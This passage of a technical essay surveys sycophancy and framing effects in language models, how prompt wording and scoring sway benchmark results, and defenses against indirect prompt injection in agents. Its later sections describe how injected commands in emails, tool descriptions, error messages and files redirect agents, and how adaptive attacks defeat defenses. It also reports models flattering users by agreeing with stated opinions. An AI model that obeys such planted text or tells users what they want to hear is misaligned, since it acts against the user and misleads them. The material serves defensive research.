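In one study, instructing the model not to be sycophantic was unreliable on its own. The instruction made Llama more sycophantic, pushed Haiku and Opus toward disagreeing with the user, and helped least when the user sounded most certain. But it reduced sycophancy in tests by Dubois and colleagues, and Huang, Fu and Ren (2026) found in *SyPS* that asking for an independent judgment tended to reduce sycophancy across nine open models. Such an instruction usually helps a little, but developers should test it on the model they are using.

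### Choosing a neutral question

A rewriter that turns opinions into questions must also choose which question to ask. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) shows how much can depend on that choice. The first version, from July 2026, covered 45 models, and the October version covers 106. Parikh asked them about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and allowed only yes or no as an answer. Asking about each option in turn cancels out any preference for one of them.

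On average, the models said yes to "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time. They said yes only 31% of the time when the prompt first named both options, because they more often said no to each. They said yes to "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time. All three are reasonable, opinion-free restatements of the same request, so two rewriters could each remove the user's view perfectly and still get different answers.

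Parikh mainly studies tag questions, such as "Luna is the better choice, right?" Compared with "Is Luna the better choice?", the tag lowered agreement by 7 points on average. Older models tended to agree more with the tag and newer ones less, perhaps because of training against sycophancy. But users' opinions still influenced the newer models. When the prompt said, "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average and went up in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6-Luna agreed 28 points less with the tag but 48 points more with the stated decision.

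That last prompt states the user's commitment and then ends with a neutral question. One-step reframing creates much the same arrangement, since the model answers a neutral question with the user's original opinion still above it. Parikh did not test reframing, but the result is another reason to discard the original request.

Studies disagree on whether models are more sycophantic when users sound more confident. Dubois and colleagues found that they are, and Bhalla and Gligorić mostly did too. In Parikh's test, however, "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in 103 of 106 models, by 27 points on average. Part of the reason may be that "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that Luna *might* be better, which is easy to accept. The gap shrank to 21 points with "I should go with Luna, maybe?", where that reading is less natural. The measures also differed. Parikh counted one-word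 answers, in which a "no" may be a refusal to choose, while Dubois and colleagues graded whole paragraphs for tone as well as agreement. A rewriter therefore can't just make the user sound less confident, because a tentative opinion can sway a model more than a firm one.

### When the restatement inherits the bias

A restatement can preserve the bias of the original message even when the original is removed. Dubois and colleagues list examples of statements that a model turned into questions, and three of the five negative statements kept their "not". For instance, "Lionel Messi is not the greatest footballer of all time" became "Is Lionel Messi not the greatest footballer of all time?" A user who claimed the opposite would presumably get the question without "not", so the target model would receive different questions about the same thing. This violates the first condition on a canonicalizer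 and may partly explain why reframed statements still drew more sycophancy than messages that were originally questions.

The reframing prompt in *Ask Don't Tell* has the model repeat a message unchanged if it is already a question, so "Why does water boil at the same temperature everywhere?" would keep its false assumption. A better instruction would have the model look for claims the question takes for granted and ask about those first.

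If the restating model accepts the user's claim, it may copy the claim into the restatement as background fact. Generating the answer in a fresh context doesn't help in that case.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so they could restate a request without being prompted. However, the original request would still be in the same context as their reasoning. Dubois and colleagues included a reasoning model, GPT-5, but report the effect of reframing only as an average over all three models. GPT-5 was the least sycophantic of the three before reframing, so it may have had less room to improve.

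Parikh's results are indirect evidence that reasoning before answering doesn't guarantee resistance to framing. When the user added "right?", Llama-3.3-70B, which doesn't reason before answering, agreed 28 points less, while DeepSeek-v3.2, which can, agreed 21 points more. The panel also includes many recent reasoning models, and "I've settled on Luna" raised agreement in nearly all of them.

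## Putting equivalent questions into one form, in advice and in benchmarks

Restating a user's message is risky because the rewriter has to decide what to leave out. Probabilities are easier to restate safely. "A 60% chance of success" and "a 40% chance of not succeeding" state the same fact, so anyone can check whether a rewrite has kept the meaning. The choice of wording can matter even without an attacker, since people describe the same odds in both ways.

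### Stating both probabilities

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* with FrameBench-HPS, a benchmark of 240 scenarios about healthcare, finance, education and careers, and legal or consumer rights. In one scenario, a user is considering investing $8,000 of their $20,000 savings in a friend's startup. Each scenario comes with four probabilities of a good outcome (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and three wordings, which makes 2,880 prompts. The gain wording gives the chance that the plan will work out, the loss wording gives the chance that it won't, and the third is meant to be neutral. Seven models had to recommend "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rate the risk from 1 to 5.

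The recommendation differed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of 6,644 complete groups (the flip rate). Only 0.63% of the groups switched between "yes" and "no". All the other changes were into or out of "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording. A test that counted only switches between "yes" and "no" would have missed almost the entire effect. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, had the highest flip rate at 63.3%, but the other six models still ranged from 21.6% (Qwen3-VL-235B) to 33.4% (GPT-5).

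The loss wording also raised the risk rating, by 0.535 points when the chance of success was 20% but by only 0.109 points when it was 80%. The size of the stated number may partly explain the difference, since the loss wording mentions an 80% chance of failure in the first case and only 20% in the second.

Zhang and colleagues then tried two remedies on 32 held-out scenarios with three of the models, using more conversational prompts and running each prompt three times.

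| Treatment | Flip rate | Yes–no reversals | Extra risk under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.20% | 0.52% | 0.363 |
| Instruction to consider both probabilities | 22.83% | 1.56% | 0.154 |
| Both probabilities stated in the prompt | 6.68% | 0.35% | −0.010 |

The last treatment, a canonical form, replaces either wording with one sentence that gives a 60% probability of a positive outcome and a 40% probability of no positive outcome. The target model then receives the same text whichever wording the user chose, so the invariance proof applies. The models still changed their recommendation 6.68% of the time, but this is probably not a framing effect, because they also did so 7.12% of the time when they got an identical conversational prompt twice. The instruction worked less well, presumably because it left the original wording in the prompt.

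This canonical form works because it adds the missing half and deletes nothing. If the probability of success is p, the probability of no success is 1 − p, so the added half was already implied and can't change the meaning. The rewriter doesn't have to judge which details matter, as the paraphraser did when it wrongly dropped Ana's train. The same treatment would work for Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, where a prompt can state that 200 people will live and 400 will die. Somebody still has to choose which half comes first, and the order might make the advice slightly more optimistic or pessimistic, but it would affect every user the same way.

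Deleting irrelevant facts is harder than fixing scrambled letters, as an experiment on GPT-3.5, an old model, illustrates. In *Robustness of Prompting*, Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) had a model repair damaged mathematics questions before answering them. Scrambled letters lowered average accuracy from 84.3% to 77.5%, and the repair raised it to 82.2%. Irrelevant facts lowered it to 58.9%, and the repair raised it only to 74.0%. The method also added a tuned instruction for answering, so the repair may not account for all of the improvement.

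FrameBench-HPS tests the easy part of canonicalization. Its prompts have a slot for the probability sentence, so a program could presumably insert the canonical sentence there. A real service would have to find the probability in the user's own words and work out its complement. If an investor writes "a 60% chance of doubling my money", the safe complement is a 40% chance of not doubling it, not a 40% chance of losing it, because the investor might break even.

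Zhang and colleagues also point out that advice can be consistent and still be bad. Most of their scenarios have no agreed right answer, so the experiment can't show whether the canonical form improved the recommendations.

### When the versions are only roughly equivalent

Other 2026 benchmarks change more than a number. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) varies the answer a question suggests. Lim and colleagues compare favorable and unfavorable wordings of a stereotype, and *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) retells dilemmas with a different emphasis.

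| Study | What changes | Main measure | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Suggested answer, negation, tags such as "right?", added premises | Share of cases answered correctly in every version | They tested no remedy |
| Lim and colleagues | Favorable or unfavorable wording | Difference in measured bias | Considering the opposite wording |
| Hwang and colleagues | Emphasis on values, time or vivid detail | Flip rate | Altering the model's internal states |

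In one legal case in *Framing QA*, a user wants to sue a chain whose local store has closed. The right category is "courts", and a tempting wrong one is "consumer". A model might be asked "Is this a courts question?" or "This is not a consumer question, correct?" Nine open models answered 52% to 61% of such yes-or-no questions correctly, but none got every version of any case right.

That result looks worse than it is. Each case has about 63 yes-or-no versions, the average accuracy is not far above guessing, and the models had to answer immediately, in at most eight tokens. Some of the versions also aren't equivalent. One asks whether the case is a courts question "based on" the user's annoyance about the closed store, and the benchmark counts "no" as correct because the reason is poor, even though the case is a courts question. Negated questions are also awkward in English, since "No, it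 isn't" and "Yes, correct" can both express agreement.

The multiple-choice results are more informative. Mistral 7B answered correctly 87.9% of the time when the question named the right option without adding a premise, and 27.5% when the question named a wrong one. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 67.3% and 61.0%, so the suggestion affected the larger model much less. Llama also got every version right in 31% of cases. With about 33 versions per case and an average accuracy of 59%, that would practically never happen if its errors were random, so they must be concentrated in particular cases.

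An obvious canonical form here is a question that lists all the options and suggests none. Kim and colleagues included that version as a baseline, and the models scored between 55% and 62% on it. The models scored higher when the question suggested the right option, and seven of the nine scored lower when it suggested a wrong one.

Lim and colleagues' method calls the model four times per question. The model answers, rewrites the question with the opposite wording, writes a guideline for treating both versions fairly, and revises its answer. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, the method cut the average difference in results between the two wordings by 92% and the bias by 93%.

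The two wordings in BBQ don't have to be equivalent. Asking which of two people is good at mathematics differs from asking which is bad at it, but if the story contains no evidence, the right answer to both is "unknown". A model that always answered "unknown" would get a perfect score on the part of BBQ that they used, so some of the improvement may come from greater caution alone.

In tests of the separate steps on Llama-3.1-8B, most of the reduction in bias came from simply asking the model to revise its answer. But on questions about gender, revision alone widened the gap between the two wordings from 3.9 to 5.1 points, and the full method narrowed it only to 2.5.

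A rewriter can't solve the problem by wording every question favorably. BBQ's unfavorable questions usually drew more biased answers, but in an open-ended test built on stereotypes, all eight models gave more harmful answers to the favorable versions. Lim and colleagues think a harmful stereotype is harder to recognize when it sounds like praise.

Hwang and colleagues built the largest of these benchmarks, with 24,070 two-way choices in moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between social roles. They also measured how often an ordinary paraphrase changed the model's choice. The table shows how often each kind of emphasis changed the choice, with the rate for paraphrases in brackets.

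| Emphasis | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values that favor the other option | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Short-term or long-term effects | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vivid detail | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

Vivid detail changed the models' choices no more often than paraphrasing did, so without the paraphrases for comparison it would have looked like a framing effect. Retellings that emphasized values or time did have effects of their own, but it is debatable whether they preserve the facts. One replaces a post's "harmful ideology" with "a contested idea raising an open debate", which describes a different post. In one set of triage cases, the emphasis on time changed 78.8% of Llama's choices. But urgency is a good reason to treat one patient before another, so a model that responds to the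 word "immediately" may be right to do so.

They report that instructing the model to evaluate the options objectively raised the overall flip rate from 28.6% to 50.7% on Llama and from 21.9% to 52.3% on Mistral. Both higher rates are close to the 50% expected if each answer were a coin toss. On Mistral, the flip rate for vivid detail, which has little effect by itself, rose from 8.6% to 48.7%. It seems more likely that the instruction made the answers erratic, or that the scoring misread them, than that the instruction strengthened the framing effects. In FrameBench-HPS, an instruction lowered the flip rate by about a third.

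Their own remedy, VALIGN, lowered the flip rate on all three models, to 13.2% on Llama, 18.2% on Mistral and 21.1% on Qwen. It tells the model to judge by its core values and changes the model's internal states as the model reads the prompt. It pushes these states in a direction derived from the model's own description of its values, and removes the directions that respond most to time and vividness. VALIGN produces no canonical text that a person could check, and it requires access to the model's internals.

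### Is the model unstable, or the scoring?

Most benchmark questions have known answers, so researchers can check whether a change in form lowers accuracy. Sclar and colleagues (2024) varied only separators, capital letters and spacing, and found differences of up to 76 percentage points on open models such as Llama, according to *Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (2025). Mizrahi and colleagues (2024) studied paraphrases, using 20 models, 39 tasks and more than 6.5 million test instances. They found that a different paraphrase could also change which model scored higher, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026).

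Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. Some scoring programs search the answer for a fixed pattern and reject a correct answer in any other format. Others use likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers instead of having it write one. Either method can mark a model wrong when it would have answered correctly in its own words.

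Researchers ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each, and had a second language model judge whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Using the judge reduced the standard deviation to half a point. It also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time. The judge made almost no difference on a mathematics benchmark whose scoring program already recognized equivalent expressions.

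This is good evidence that bad scoring had exaggerated the problem, but it doesn't show that the models give stable answers. Human annotators checked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 templates. Only 73% of the questions were consistently right or consistently wrong, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 52%. Hua and colleagues present these figures as support for their case. The figures do support it for benchmark averages, where gains on some questions can offset losses on others, but a user who asks one question once gets no such averaging.

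The wording of the judge's prompt can vary too. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared four models using five wordings of the judging prompt. On a reading-comprehension test, the rankings under different wordings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.18, where 0 means no relation. Qwen3.6-Plus ranked anywhere from first to fourth. Each ranking used 100 samples per task, so chance may explain part of the variation in rankings. The judges' agreement with human ratings hardly changed across wordings.

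### What newer measurements show

In recent studies, the effect of changing the prompt ranges from almost nothing to a complete reshuffling of results. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on the American law school entrance exam with no special prompt, with an expert persona and with a strict answer format. Frontier models from 2025 scored 97% to 99% on 1,037 questions under all three conditions, and none of the differences were significant. Models this close to a perfect score have few answers left to change, so the result may not carry over to harder tests.

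*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, reports a more typical result. Changing the prompt moved a typical model's overall score by 0.034, about 14% of the gap between the best and worst of its 15 models. Some models still shifted by as many as seven places in the ranking, mostly in the middle, where scores were close together. The top and bottom groups stayed the same.

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) found much larger effects when it ran 12 models under 26 configurations, which varied the scoring rule as well as the template. Eight of the 12 models ranked in the top three under at least one configuration. Mixtral-8x7B, a model from 2023, ranked eleventh in the reference configuration and first in another. Gemma 4 31B ranked first in the reference configuration but fell to ninth or tenth under likelihood scoring. This supports Hua and colleagues, who criticize likelihood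 scoring among other methods, but likelihood scoring is still the default in widely used evaluation software.

Scoring can't explain all the variation, though. For questions about images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) controlled for the order of the options and still found that the ranking of seven models varied across 48 equivalent formats.

Answers can also vary with the order of the options, even when the average is stable. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) rotated the three options of each question in a test of social bias. Using a single fixed order would have misstated the overall rate of "unknown" answers by only 0.21 percentage points, but the answers to 7.8% of the questions switched between "unknown" and a definite answer depending on position. Current frontier models can have a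 small position bias too. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports that in nearly 30,000 answers about military escalation, Claude chose the first of five shuffled options 22.1% of the time instead of the expected 20%.

A program can easily canonicalize the order of the options by sorting them alphabetically. The model then gets the same text for every original order, but it still favors options in certain positions, so the bias becomes consistent without going away. Rotating the options and averaging the results cancels the position bias, and it takes little compute because four options need only four rotations. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, argues that changing the order in this way is the only workable remedy for models that researchers can reach only through a company's servers. Telling the model that the order is random doesn't eliminate the bias.

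### One standard prompt or many

In a hypothetical test, two models answer the same 100 multiple-choice questions under three templates. One template labels the options with letters, one labels them with numbers, and one leaves them unlabeled.

| Correct answers out of 100 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 80 | 76 |
| Numbers | 72 | 76 |
| No labels | 79 | 75 |
| Average | 77.0 | 75.7 |
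| Correct under all three | 68 | 74 |
| Correct under at least one | 84 | 78 |

Model A scores higher when the options are labeled with letters, and model B scores higher when they are labeled with numbers. A better scoring program would restore model A's lead if it lost its eight points by writing out the option instead of giving its number, but not if it chose different options.

In the LSAT study, Claude Opus 4 got 76 of 77 questions right under one prompt and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 74. Under another prompt, Gemini got 76 and Claude got 74. A two-question difference could easily be due to chance, so neither result shows which model is better.

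In a benchmark, a fixed standard prompt serves as the canonical form. It takes little effort and makes results easy to reproduce, but the choice of prompt may determine which model scores highest, because some changes help one model and hurt another. In *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026), which tested calculations about electricity grids, the same change of format moved the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in opposite directions. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tried six wordings on six models, and the wording that was best for four of them was not the best for Qwen3-32B.

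A benchmark's original wording also affects scores. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that paraphrasing the questions lowered models' scores significantly but left their rankings fairly stable. The scores may have dropped because the models had seen the original questions during training.

Letting developers pick their own prompt creates a different problem, because the published score may be higher than the model typically achieves. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) studied embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Most of the published scores were above the median that the same model achieved across a range of plausible prompts. This can happen without cheating if a developer reports the score from the prompt that worked best during development.

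The alternative is to report results over many prompts. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes the three measures in the last rows of the table. Model A has a slightly better average, but model B is more dependable because it answers 74 questions correctly under every template, compared with 68 for model A. The last row shows how much each model could gain from a perfect choice of template for each question, and model A could gain more. The number of questions answered correctly under every template can fall but not rise as researchers add templates, so it is comparable only between tests that use the same templates. This is another reason to be cautious about the zeros in *Framing QA*, which uses 63 versions of each case.

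Running 12 templates takes 12 times as much compute as running one, and the average depends on which templates the researchers include. A single prompt is the right choice when a service will put every question into that form before the model sees it, because the benchmark then measures the system people will use. For a chatbot whose users phrase questions in their own words, the score under one prompt is weak evidence of how often a rewording would change the answer.

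## Removing instructions from text an agent reads

A benchmark designer can put a whole prompt into standard form because every part of it comes from one author. An agent, a model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as an email program, also reads text from strangers. Turning all of that text into plain requests would help an attacker, because an injected instruction would become a plain request too.

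The canonical form for prompt injection therefore has to treat the two kinds of text differently. Let the prompt be (U, D), where U is the user's request and D is the outside material. The canonicalizer returns (U, s(D)), where the sanitizer s keeps the factual content of D and drops the commands. Two prompts are equivalent if they contain the same request and their outside material has the same factual content. If D′ is D with an injected command added, then s(D′) = s(D), so the model gets the same input with or without the attack.

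A sentence like Priya's "Please bring a laptop" is hard to sanitize because it is a command that also tells the reader something about the event. A sanitizer could delete it or report it as "Priya asks people to bring a laptop". Reporting keeps the information, but it would also keep an injected command in reported form, so the sanitized document with the injection, s(D′), would no longer equal the sanitized original, s(D).

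### One email's path through an agent

Suppose a user writes, "Put Priya's workshop in my calendar and tell me what I need to do for it." Priya's email reads:

"The workshop is on Thursday at 14:00 in room 5. Please bring a laptop. If you can't come, write to Tomás at the address below by Wednesday."

1. The model reads the request and calls the email tool to find Priya's message.
2. The email program returns a record with separate fields for the sender, date, subject and body.
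3. The sanitizer receives this record, and in some designs the user's request as well. It returns something like "Workshop on Thursday, 14:00, room 5. Attendees need a laptop. People who can't come tell Tomás by Wednesday."
4. The software adds the sanitized text to the model's context. The model never sees the original.
5. The model proposes a calendar entry. Some designs add a check here, before anything happens.
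6. The calendar program reports the result, which also goes through the sanitizer, since any tool can return text that a stranger wrote.
7. The model answers the user.

### Rewriting every tool result

The most direct design has a language model clean everything in step 3. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, call this a tool-output firewall. They tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack. With GPT-4o as the agent, the firewall reduced attack success from 57.7% to 0%. The agent completed more tasks under attack (69.2% instead of 50.0%) but fewer without an attack (74.1% instead of 83.0%). It did consistently worse on nine tasks. In two, the firewall had removed something the agent needed. In the other seven, the agent had the information but still failed.

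A second firewall, which strips private information from what the agent sends to its tools, left attack success at 18.2% when used alone. No attacks succeeded with the sanitizer alone, and adding the second firewall to it lowered task completion to 58.4% when there was no attack.

A language model that cleans text may follow instructions in the text instead of removing them, just as GPT-3.5 sometimes answered questions it was meant to paraphrase. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary paraphrasing as a defense in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, and the paraphraser carried out the injected task itself in 82.7% of cases. Paraphrasing still scored well because the instruction had usually disappeared by the time the text reached the target model, but a paraphraser that follows injected instructions is tolerable only if it has no tools of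 its own.

Like emails and web pages, tool descriptions and error messages are untrusted text. An agent chooses its tools by reading their descriptions, and a malicious provider can put instructions in a description or in a fake error message. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a sanitizer that separates statements from instructions in this material. If a description contains both an explanation of the tool and an instruction to run another tool first, the sanitizer keeps only the explanation. VIGIL then drafts several courses of action, and a verifier compares each with limits derived from the user's request alone.

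On SIREN, a benchmark with 959 attacks of this kind, VIGIL cut the attack success rate from 73.8% to 8.1% with Qwen3-max as the agent. Task completion without an attack fell from 79.6% to 74.5%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell much more, from 65.3% to 40.8%.

Without the sanitizer, attack success on Qwen3-max rose to 24.2%, and without the verifier it rose to 45.1%. On AgentDojo's attacks, which come through emails and documents, the sanitizer mattered more than the verifier. VIGIL was least effective against attacks that advertised a malicious tool as a better version of a normal one. These succeeded 24.0% of the time on Qwen3-max and 38.0% on Gemini. Because an advertisement gives no order, it contains little for a sanitizer to remove.

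### Deleting words or sentences

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) deletes text instead of rewriting it. A small model labels each token by whether it is part of an instruction to an AI system, and the program removes the tokens that are. The model can only label tokens, so the most an injected instruction can do to it is cause wrong labels.

The labels depend on whom a sentence addresses. One training email asks its recipient to submit an application and make a payment, then gives an order to the recipient's email assistant, and only that order is labeled. CommandSans should therefore leave "Please bring a laptop" in Priya's email, which is what this user needs.

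Das and colleagues trained one version on ordinary text and another with added examples of attacks. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the second version cut attack success from 34.7% to 3.5%. Task completion without an attack rose from 69.1% to 77.3%, but the difference is eight tasks out of 97 and could be chance. The added examples didn't help on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables, news articles and code, where the first version cut attack success from 57.1% to 13.8% and the second cut it only to 26.5%.

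SONAR, the method that Datta and colleagues propose, deletes whole sentences. It uses a model that estimates whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For the user's instruction I and each sentence Sᵢ in the document, SONAR computes:

- aᵢ, the probability that I implies Sᵢ minus the probability that I contradicts Sᵢ
- cᵢ, the probability that Sᵢ contradicts I
- qᵢ = z(cᵢ) + z(−aᵢ), where z counts standard deviations from the document's average

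SONAR deletes a sentence if its score qᵢ is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the document's average. It also deletes neighbors that also conflict with the instruction or are closely tied to it in meaning. A separate test marks sentences that read like commands. If nothing qualifies, SONAR still deletes the sentence with the highest score.

That last rule matters for short texts. Among three numbers, none can be more than √2 (about 1.41) standard deviations above their average, so no sentence in a three-sentence document can reach the threshold. Priya's email has three sentences, and SONAR would always delete at least one of them. It would probably delete the sentence about the laptop, which reads like a command, but it could delete the one giving the time and the room.

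Datta and colleagues report that changing the threshold did not change their results, which they take as a sign that the scores separate attacks cleanly. The forced deletion may partly explain the unchanged results, since the clean documents in that test averaged 2.2 sentences.

With SONAR in front of Llama-3-8B, four kinds of attack succeeded 0% to 1.9% of the time on the same test set, AlpacaFarm. On clean prompts, the share of answers that kept to the user's task fell from 95.9% to 90.9%. This measure excludes factual correctness, so it may not reflect an answer that gives the wrong room because the sentence with the right one was deleted.

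### Extracting only the required fields

Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, have the model specify in advance which data it expects, in what format and within what limits. To make a calendar entry, for example, the agent needs a date, a time and a room. A second step extracts only the values that fit. An injected command is not a date, a time or a room, so this step leaves it out, along with every fact that the task doesn't require.

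This works for the first half of the user's request but not for the second, because the agent can't explain what the user needs to do without reading the body of the email. For such cases, Yu and colleagues add a module that gives the text to the model and checks whether it tries to call a tool. If it does, the model removes the passage that triggered the call.

On AgentDojo, using both modules cut attack success on Qwen3-32B from 29.8% to 0.1% under the strongest of three attacks. But when there was no attack, the agent completed only 45.4% of tasks, down from 83.5%. With extraction alone, and the extracting model able to see the whole conversation, the agent completed 72.2% of tasks, and average attack success was 0.7%, compared with 10.3% without a defense. (Both averages include a condition with no attack, which counts as 0%.) The second module therefore removes a small remaining risk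 but greatly reduces the share of tasks the agent completes.

### Intervening when the agent acts

Most text that an agent reads is harmless, and cleaning all of it costs time and sometimes facts. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, wait until the agent proposes a consequential action, such as sending money, and then measure which part of the context is responsible. If Y is the action, C the whole context and X one part of it, the influence of X is:

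Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

CausalArmor sanitizes any tool result that influences the agent's action more than the user's request does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent's probability of making a payment is 0.6 given the whole context, 0.5 without the user's request and 0.003 without a certain web page. The request's influence is log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, and the page's is log(0.6/0.003), or about 5.3. Because the page has more influence, CausalArmor rewrites it to keep only relevant facts, blanks out the reasoning the agent wrote after reading it, and has the agent choose again. Blanking the reasoning lowered average attack success from 1.8% to 0.3%, because an agent can still act on an attacker's claims that it has already written down.

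The test could also flag a legitimate action. For example, the calendar entry depends on Priya's email, since the model couldn't know the time without it. But a false alarm does little harm, because it leads to a rewrite rather than a refusal.

On AgentDojo with Gemini 3 Pro, CausalArmor cut attack success from 5.1% to 0.1%, but it also lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 92.8% to 86.6%. Tasks took 1.22 times as long with CausalArmor as with no defense, and 1.78 times as long with PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injections in tool results. On DoomArena, a harder test in which the attacker reads the conversation and can alter a shop's product catalog, CausalArmor cut attack success from 88.9% to 3.7%.

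Kim and colleagues also prove that the chance of a successful attack is at most T · M · e^−(β+γ), where T is the number of steps and M is the number of malicious actions available. β measures how strongly the model favors the right action when the suspicious text is absent, and γ is the margin that sanitizing adds. With 10 steps, 5 malicious actions and β + γ = 8, the bound is 1.7%. But the proof assumes that γ is positive, meaning that the sanitizer works.

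*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) uses fixed rules to check an action's recipient. The rules allow the action if the user named the recipient or a tool returned the recipient in a field meant for identities. A reply to Priya passes because her address is in the sender field, which the email program fills in. Tomás's address is in the body, where anyone could have written it, so a message to him fails this check, but further rules or a small local language model can still approve it. The model is not allowed to approve a recipient found in text that the sanitizer removed.

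SPILLWAY's sanitizer also uses fixed rules and calls no model. It removes forged chat turns, passages that address the agent about its task, and claims that a payee's account number has changed. Averaged over three models and AgentDojo's four areas, the attack success rate fell from 30.5% to 0%, and task completion without an attack fell only from 54.0% to 52.2%.

One of the sanitizer's rules matches the benchmark's attack template, which gives it an unfair advantage on that benchmark. On Qwen3-8B, the destination check stopped every attack without the sanitizer, so the security result doesn't depend on that rule. The sanitizer did raise the share of tasks completed under attack by about 10 percentage points in the Slack and travel areas, because an agent that never reads the injected command doesn't waste effort on it.

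### Why the figures can't be ranked

The table shows each design on a benchmark from its own paper. The arrows run from no defense to the defended system.

| Design | Source | Benchmark and agent model | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-output firewall | Bhagwatkar and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 57.7% → 0% | 83.0% → 74.1% |
| CommandSans, with attack examples | Das and colleagues | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 34.7% → 3.5% | 69.1% → 77.3% |
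| VIGIL | Lin and colleagues | SIREN, Qwen3-max | 73.8% → 8.1% | 79.6% → 74.5% |
| Tool result parsing, both modules | Yu and colleagues | AgentDojo, Qwen3-32B | 29.8% → 0.1% | 83.5% → 45.4% |
| SONAR | Datta and colleagues | AlpacaFarm, Llama-3-8B | 0–1.9% when defended | 95.9% → 90.9% (kept to the task) |
| CausalArmor | Kim and colleagues | AgentDojo, Gemini 3 Pro | 5.1% → 0.1% | 92.8% → 86.6% |
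| SPILLWAY | Lim and colleagues | AgentDojo, mean of three models | 30.5% → 0% | 54.0% → 52.2% |

The attack column doesn't reliably rank the systems, because results vary between papers. The papers in the first two rows both ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo without a defense and used the same type of attack, but attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time in one and 34.7% in the other. That gap is far larger than any between the defended systems. The two papers used different numbers of test cases (949 and 629), and other details of the set-up may have differed too. Results for the same defense also vary. MELON, which reruns the agent with the user's task hidden and looks for the same actions, let through 0.95% of AgentDojo attacks in the firewall paper's comparison and 9.4% in SPILLWAY's, which used weaker models.

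Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the benchmarks are flawed. Some of AgentDojo's injections overwrite information that the task requires, such as the amount on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attacker. The scoring can also fail an agent that sends the right message and then an extra one. Fixing such problems raised the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed under attack, with no defense, from 60.9% to 72.2%.

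Another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, gives the agent malicious tools that it didn't choose and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate without a defense dropped from 73.6% to 9.3%. The researchers who reported this drop advise against using Agent Security Bench or InjecAgent, which doesn't measure whether the agent completes its task.

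Their main complaint is that the benchmarks' attacks are too weak. The firewall's 0% holds for AgentDojo's standard attacks. When they added more deceptive attacks and then a language model that revised its attacks for up to ten rounds, the attack success rate in the Slack tasks rose to 30.0% against the firewall and 75.5% against PromptArmor. Other defenses have also failed against adaptive attackers, so a zero in the table is best read as applying only to that benchmark's attacks. The paper's claim of "perfect security" on existing benchmarks therefore mostly reflects how weak their attacks are, and even on those benchmarks it isn't fully accurate, since 16.3% of attacks on Agent Security Bench succeeded.

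*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a more realistic test, in which agents work at a command line on 40 long tasks, such as repairing and deploying software. The attacks are placed in file names, file contents, settings, terminal output and archives. Across 19 models, attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time without a defense. On a subset where attacks worked especially well, they still succeeded about 44% of the time when separate safety classifiers were used. Stricter instructions in the agent's prompt lowered the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, though the reduction in completed tasks varied between models.

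Some of the designs above would be hard to use in that setting. Terminal output is usually one stream of text, with no sender field for SPILLWAY to check. A file that explains how to install a program consists largely of instructions the agent is supposed to follow.

### When the data should contain instructions

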